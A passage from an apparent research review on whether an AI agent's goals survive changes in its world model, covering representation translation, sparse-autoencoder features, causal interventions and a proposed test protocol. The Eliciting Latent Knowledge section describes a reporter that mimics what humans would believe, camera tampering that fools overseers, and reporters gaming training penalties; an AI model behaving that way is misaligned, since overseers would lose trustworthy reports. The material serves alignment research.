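- Translation should preserve the similarities between passages.

A translated vector counts as correct if the nearest of 8,192 target vectors belongs to the same passage. Translations between Granite and GTR, two models with different architectures, are correct 99% of the time. The lowest figure for any pair is 82%. Some of the perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a few pairs of models are so similar that the untranslated vectors already give the right match.

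This is close to what de Blanc wanted, a map found from structure alone. It can work because the collection of texts has few symmetries that would let one passage stand in for another. In the two-room world it would fail for the same reason his method did. Its success also depends on the kind of text. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, the success rate for translating from GTR to another model, E5, fell from 84% to 1%, although it stayed at 100% for one pair of similar models. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

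### Moving steering directions between language models

Murphy and Brostow tested whether directions that change a language model's output also carry over to another model. For each word, they calculated the direction in the hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotation kept 92% of the best linear map's steering effect, which is more agreement than the theorems for next-word predictors guarantee. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) reports that rotations worked best of the translation methods it compared, though directions computed inside the target model usually worked better.

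The effect extends to images. Murphy and Brostow subtracted the representation of "dog" from that of "elephant" in a model trained only on text. They rotated the result into the coordinates of a model that processes images and added it to the representation of a dog photograph. The second model then identified the animal as an elephant.

Methods for reading a concept in a model and methods for changing it may not transfer equally well to other models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between three language models using neutral text, then moved probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment, using one rule for probes and another for steering directions. They compared steering directions at a fixed side effect, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on neutral text with and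 without steering. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering kept less in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance.

If that pattern holds, it favours an agent that only needs to read utilities off predicted states. But those figures come from ordinary texts, and an agent that optimises a moved probe could make the probe's errors far more common, as with Carol's coin.

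A temperature of 10°C is 50°F, but a rise of 10°C is a rise of 18°F, because the constant 32 applies only to temperatures, not to differences between them. Steering directions are differences, so Sadeghi and Becker leave the constant out, as does *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). That paper reports that directions for changing the language of a response transferred well between two Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) includes the constant in its formula for moving steering vectors, so shifting the origin of the hidden space would change the result for the same displacement.

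### Features that depend on the random seed

Lang and Forré suggest that sparse autoencoders could linearly translate a language model's hidden states into human concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long list. People can often say what a feature responds to, such as legal citations or adverbs of frequency.

Training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed can produce a different list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the reading directions and the writing directions. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama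 3 8B shared only 30% of them, while those with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Overlap was lower with larger feature lists and higher with longer training or an older type of autoencoder.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. They used a different model and a smaller list of features, and their test was more lenient because it compared only the writing directions. Features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions.

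Although those features were different each time, together they covered nearly the same region of the hidden space. This can happen if the autoencoders choose different axes for the same space. Take four perpendicular directions in a four-dimensional space:

> First list: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) ...

Each list of directions describes every point in the space, but no direction in the first list has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the second, so the test finds no shared features.

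An agent whose utility function refers to "feature 5,312" could therefore lose its goal when someone retrains the autoencoder. Storing the utility function as a direction in the hidden space would avoid this, because retraining the autoencoder doesn't change that space. Ignoring every unstable feature would be unsafe, because a feature with little effect on predicted words may still track something rare that people care about.

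### Do networks converge on the same representation?

Translation would be easier if all capable networks ended up with much the same representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that larger and better networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Some of the newest support comes from Murphy and Brostow, who compared 23 language models from five families using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The score rose from 0.50 in the first layers to 0.78 in late ones, but was 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The score also rose with model size up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off. Rotated directions could also steer image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

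*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the similarity scores used to measure convergence can rise simply because networks get wider or deeper. Suppose two unrelated layers have a 1% chance of reaching a certain score, and a researcher reports the best score over all pairs of layers. If the pairs were independent, two 10-layer networks would reach that score 63% of the time, and two 30-layer networks almost always. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for these effects, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart they were.

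Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when applied to a maximum over layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. Murphy and Brostow avoid this problem by comparing layers at the same relative depth.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different objection. It reports that untrained models were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained models were (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from shared architecture. This weakens the evidence from similarity scores but doesn't explain the steering results, since an untrained network has no learned direction for "elephant".

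*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a claim of convergence is neither true nor false until someone specifies which transformations count as leaving a representation the same. If too many transformations count, agreement is trivial. For example, with 1,000 sentences and hidden states of 4,000 numbers, a linear map can usually match a network's states exactly to random numbers. If the transformations must preserve distances, networks of different sizes will rarely agree.

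The right class for an agent depends on what its values use. Agreement about neighbours may be enough to carry over a category such as "dog", but a side-effect penalty needs distances. Even strong convergence among today's networks would be limited evidence about a future physics model, because those networks learn from overlapping data that describe the world in today's terms.

### Has anyone moved a value?

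Most of these experiments transfer descriptive content, such as which animal is in a photograph. Truthfulness and sentiment are closer to values, but a direction that detects a favourable review does not rank outcomes. The driving experiments transfer a controller that learned from rewards how to choose actions, but not the reward function that trained it.

The nearest attempt with language models is Syed (2026), *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, which trained four small models on insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks, and Syed measured this effect by counting code in the answers to 115 questions that had nothing to do with programming. Subtracting a "misalignment direction" within the same model reduced the count by 21 to 51. When Syed moved the direction between models with a linear map, six of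 the twelve transfers reduced the count by 13 to 46. But random or perpendicular directions of the same size worked about as well in the second model, so the experiment doesn't show that the misalignment direction itself carried over.

Results are more positive for image generators. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) takes the difference between a generator trained on a reward and its original version, which it interprets as a reward direction, and adds it to another generator while that generator produces an image. In one test within the FLUX family, this recovered 70% of the first generator's improvement on a human-preference score. Something learned from a reward therefore transferred, but a higher average score doesn't show that the second generator ranks all images as the first one would.

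Other studies find value-like structure without moving a utility function. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses probes to read a model's preferences from its hidden states. The probes work from the early layers on, but their directions agree with each other only from about layer 26. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) moves probes for ethical frameworks between a Llama and a Qwen model, and concludes that moral concepts are partly shared between models. Those probes identify which framework a piece of reasoning uses, but two models that agree an argument is utilitarian could still disagree about whether to follow it.

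## Testing the requirements on learned models

To test whether a trained neural network's conclusions survive a change of physics, researchers first have to find the part of the network that represents a concept such as "diamond" or "warm room", because the network has no list of states in which to look it up. They then have to choose a refinement whose correct effect is known beforehand and count the conclusions that change. Most of the research so far is about finding concepts, and it shows that a search can easily seem to succeed even when the network doesn't represent the concept.

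### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its main component is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's view so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, also gets a high rating. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must have computed something about the swap or the tampering. The problem is how to extract that information.

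The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state. People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A *direct translator* works out the human concept from the predictor's variables, for example by checking what the predictor places at each point in the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video.

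| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | an obvious photograph | no | no |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | the diamond | no | yes |

People can label only the first three rows reliably, and the two reporters agree on those rows. If the labels include human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it makes the same mistakes.

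The diamond maximizer needed a direct translator, a map φ from the states of an unfamiliar model to familiar states. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor reasons with an explicit probabilistic model and the difficulty is matching its variables to human ones.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers several ways to get better labels. Someone who operates the vault could label tricks that a viewer would miss, but a reporter could match those labels by simulating a viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of. AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but training may teach the predictor more efficiently than research can teach people. People could instead adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond", which brings back the original problem.

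Another approach is to favour reporters with a suitable internal structure. A training method that prefers simple reporters could find the direct translator for a coarse physics model, but find the human simulator once the model gains detail. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor's physics. The direct translator may need an extra layer of translation for each level of description, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields.

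One could also penalise reporters that can answer only after the predictor has computed the predicted video, which it does last. This fails if a thief tampers with the camera so that it shows the diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Right after the tampering, the predictor's variables determine what people will believe, but not what will happen to the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

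There is also an argument that no finite set of labels can be enough. Suppose a method always finds a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside its labels. We can add that case to the labels and run the method again. If the process never gets stuck, it ends with correct answers in every case, including those that nobody foresaw.

Some of those answers depend on what people value. If surgery turned a dog into its own mirror image, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food, whose molecules would have the wrong handedness. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Mirroring therefore matters for "healthy dog" but not for "diamond", and labels about ordinary dogs and diamonds don't contain that information.

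This does not prove that the task is impossible. The process may get stuck, and a reporter could answer "unclear" in borderline cases, so that the planner looks for plans that keep the diamond plainly safe. Answering "unclear" works if the reporter can tell where the clear cases end, but in the dog example even this requires some knowledge of what the owner cares about. Labels can rule out reporters that disagree with them, but choosing among the rest requires a further assumption about how concepts extend to new cases.

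### Copying values from one run to another

If we can't tell from a reporter's answers which concept it uses, we can intervene inside the network. An interchange intervention copies some of the network's internal activations from one run into another. Suppose a network receives two pairs of symbols and must answer "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first computes L, which records whether the first pair matches, and then checks whether the second pair gives the same result.

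1. Run the network on a base input, such as A A B C. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, such as D E F F. Here L is false.
3. Return to the base run, replace the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds L with its value from the source run, and let the network finish.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. L is now false and the second pair still doesn't match, so the answer should be "yes".

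Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. Guessing would give about 50% in this task if both answers were equally common.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore first apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then apply the inverse. Distributed alignment search trains the map to maximize the accuracy, usually allowing only rotations or similar linear maps.

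Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, that every layer has hidden states leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. The map can then work like a lookup table that assigns each input's hidden state the values the algorithm would have for that input. When someone mixes values from two runs, the inverse map sends the mixture to a hidden state that produces the required answer.

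Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. On the matching-pairs task, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A 410-million-parameter model began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout, even before training. Linear maps followed the model's performance more closely.

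Despite the high scores, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's own training. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this kind of failure to reply to the theorem. They accept that any such map gives real control over the network, so the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. If a child really solves the matching task by comparing two pairs of shapes or faces, the same method should work for arrows. This is the right standard for an agent whose physics model is about to change, because its concepts will have to work on inputs that weren't used to find them.

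Restricting the search to linear maps isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like one concept. For example, suppose a network describes the subject of a sentence by two numbers, g and n. The number g is −1 for male and +1 for female, and n is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The network picks "are" over "is" when n is positive and never uses g.

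The state can also be written as u = g and v = n − g. "The man" then has u = −1 and v = 0, and "the woman" has u = 1 and v = −2. Copying u from "the woman" into "the man" gives u = 1 and v = 0, which means g = 1 and n = 1. The network now outputs "are", as if the subject's gender controlled the verb, but that connection comes from the map to u and v.

The paper found the same effect in real language models. One test looked at how Llama 3.1 8B (2024) handles the "carry" in two-digit addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 carries a one and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations had failed to locate the carry in this model, but allowing an extra linear map on two dimensions was enough to control the tens digit. When the researchers deleted those two dimensions, however, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1%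 normally and about 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. This suggests that the model hardly uses those dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive because networks can compensate for missing parts.

A high score therefore doesn't show that someone has found the concept the network uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact causal abstraction guarantees that two models agree under matching interventions, but doesn't guarantee where the detailed model represents each coarse variable. A more convincing test would fix the type of map in advance, use new kinds of input, repeat the search on an untrained network, and check what happens when the supposed concept is missing.

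### Features that split

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features, find candidate concepts without a proposed algorithm. If x is the hidden state, fᵢ the strength of feature i and dᵢ its direction, training minimises

|x − Σ fᵢdᵢ − b|² + λ · S(f),

where b is a constant vector and S is a penalty that grows as more features are active or their strengths increase. The designer chooses the number of features in the list, or dictionary.

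A larger dictionary may replace a broad feature with several narrower ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines this feature splitting as dividing a broad feature into nearly separate parts that together cover it. Such a split closely resembles a refinement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a feature for the word "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank".

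In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the language model GPT-2. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and checked whether the sum came closer to the original hidden state. Some features only repeated what the smaller dictionary already covered, but others added something new. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

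They also found features that combined several others. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square using "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination and use only one at a time, which lowers the penalty S. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Parts like these explained 55% of the variation in the original directions.

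Combined features don't fit the definition of a refinement. "Blue square" belongs to both "blue" and "square", so no map sends each new feature to a single old one. An agent that gives 1 unit of utility to "blue" can still keep its values by giving 1 unit to each of the three blue shapes. But it would have to know which features those are, and it can't learn that from the change in the dictionary.

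Absorption is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short". Another feature that already responds to "short" can absorb the information about the first letter, so that one feature is active instead of two. Similarly, a diamond maximizer that counted uses of a "diamond" feature could miss every industrial diamond if a narrower feature had absorbed them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in one comparison, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. One way to detect absorption is to train a separate probe for the broad concept and look for cases where the probe responds but the feature doesn't.

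More recent evidence suggests that some of the instability is temporary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that a network's representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. By analogy, a single word for a tree beside a sidewalk might save effort in a small vocabulary, but it would make it hard to describe a tree on its own, which favors separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

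They tested the theory on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two large text embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. Between 26% and 59% of features also matched across dictionaries trained on different kinds of text.

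This is encouraging for anyone who wants stable concepts, but the theory requires a suitable level of sparsity, and about 30% of the smaller dictionaries' features still lacked a match somewhere. An agent therefore can't assume that the feature its utility depends on is stable. Retraining the dictionary is still a useful test because the network and all its predictions stay the same, so any resulting change in the agent's choices can't be due to new physics.

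### Right orbits, wrong forces

A network may predict the world accurately without containing the physical quantities an agent's values refer to. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets, and it predicted future orbits accurately. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, to see whether it would generalise according to Newton's laws. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different law for different parts of the data. They concluded that it had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb.

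A model can predict orbits without representing forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity, and a network that fits an ellipse to a planet's path so far can continue that path. But if an agent's goal mentioned force, no single quantity in this network would correspond to it. A map from the network's internal values to force, fitted to one part of the data, would give wrong values in another.

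Different training can produce different physics. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues had transformers predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to the training inputs. The networks then learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also limited them to the most recent positions, the networks developed representations of Newtonian force. A few recent positions show too little of the path to fit an ellipse reliably, but they are enough for a rule like Newton's:

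next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Before asking whether an agent's values survive new physics, a tester should check which physics the network has learned, preferably on cases where an ellipse and a force law make different predictions. With a force law, a planet's next position can be estimated from its last two positions and its acceleration. For example, a planet that moves from 10 to 12 along one axis, with an acceleration of −1 and a time step of 1, will next be at about 13.

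### Gambles and subdivided options

Other tests look only at what a model chooses or says. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome. They did the same for gambles. If a model follows expected utility, an even chance of outcomes worth 8 and 2 should have an estimated utility of 5, the average of the two. They found that the estimates for gambles came closer to this average in larger models.

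Averaging over a given list of outcomes doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore how finely someone divides the list. To test that, one could offer the same gamble in two forms:

The first gamble offers an even chance of 1 kilogram of diamond or nothing. The second offers a 25% chance of 1 kilogram of carbon-12 diamond, a 25% chance of 1 kilogram of carbon-13 diamond and a 50% chance of nothing.

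If isotopes don't matter to the goal, both forms should have the same value. If 1 kilogram is worth 1, an agent that uses the stated probabilities values each form at ½. An agent that gives every listed outcome equal weight values the first at ½ and the second at ⅔.

A similar check uses the probabilities a model states. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 40%, and in separate conversations gives 25% each to "rain with wind" and "rain without wind". The parts add up to 50%, so dividing the event has raised its total stated probability. The questions should go in separate conversations because a model given all three together can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this effect of dividing an event in people in 1994. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), found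 that language models' probabilities often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors.

Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced, so neither measures how often current models make these errors. A more basic limitation is that rewording a prompt adds detail to the question but doesn't change the network's model of physics. A model could treat both diamond gambles alike and still fail to identify diamond after learning about nuclei.

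### A proposed test

The following protocol is a proposal, not a report of an experiment. It uses an artificial workshop so that the tester knows which details matter and which choices are right.

The goal is to have as much diamond as possible by the end of the day. A coarse simulation of a workshop records the mass of each diamond and whether it is hot, and a hot diamond burns one time in ten. A fine simulation of the same workshop also records whether each diamond consists of carbon-12 or carbon-13, which affects nothing else in the simulation, and whether each storage jar contains nitrogen or oxygen. Hot diamonds burn in oxygen but not in nitrogen, and one jar in ten contains oxygen, so hot diamonds still burn one time in ten overall.

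1. *Train matched networks.* One network learns to predict the coarse simulation and another learns to predict the fine one. They have the same architecture and training budget. The tester trains several copies of each from different random seeds.
2. *Locate the goal.* The tester finds "amount of diamond" in the coarse network using a type of map chosen in advance, with the controls described above: new inputs, an untrained network and deletion of the supposed concept.
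3. *Translate it.* The method under test carries the goal into the fine network without seeing the correct utilities there.
4. *Compare choices.* The agent makes the same decisions with each network. In one set of cases, the only new information is about isotopes. In the other, information about the jars reverses the correct choice.
5. *Count two kinds of error.* A *false change* is a choice that changes because of isotopes. A *missed change* is a failure to switch when the jars make another option better.

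For example, suppose the agent must choose between a hot 6-kilogram diamond and a hot 5-kilogram one, each in its own jar. In the coarse model they are worth 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the agent should choose the larger. Learning that the larger one contains carbon-13 should change nothing. But if the larger one's jar contains oxygen and the other contains nitrogen, the values become 0 and 5, and the agent should switch to the smaller one.

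The two types of error need separate scores because a single score can make a useless agent look accurate. If 900 of 1,000 cases concern isotopes, where the conclusion should stay the same, an agent that never changes its conclusions is right 90% of the time.

| Agent | False changes | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes a choice | 0% | 100% |
| Changes one choice in five at random | 20% | 80% |
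| Always changes its choice | 100% | 0% |

The rates add up to 100% for any agent that changes its choices equally often in both sets of cases. A good translation method must therefore bring the total well below 100%, ideally close to zero.

The tester also needs to measure how much the choices vary without any new physics. If two coarse networks trained from different seeds disagree in 4% of decisions, and a coarse and a fine network disagree in 5% of the isotope cases, most of those false changes are probably due to random variation in training. The tester should score rankings and verdicts on individual stones separately from the choice, since either can change while the choice stays the same.

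Two more sets of cases would make the test harder to pass by accident. In the first, a perfect glass copy replaces the diamond, and the network's camera input looks the same. The simulation records the truth, so the tester can check directly for the human simulator, which nobody can do with a real vault and an undetectable fake. The second set contains lumps that are partly graphite, for which the original goal gives no clear answer, and the tester should count how often the agent asks for guidance instead of guessing.

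An agent that makes no false changes in 300 independent cases could still have a true error rate of about 1%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of making no errors in the test. Errors may also become more common once the agent searches for plans with the highest translated utility, as with Carol's coin, so the tester should score those plans too.

Passing these tests would not show that the method can handle a real scientific revolution. The workshop's designers wrote both simulations, so every fine state has a coarse counterpart and the list of relevant details is complete. Neither is true of the move from atoms to quantum fields. No one can write a simulation that supplies the right answers for friendship or honesty, so success with "amount of diamond" would not show that the method works for them either.
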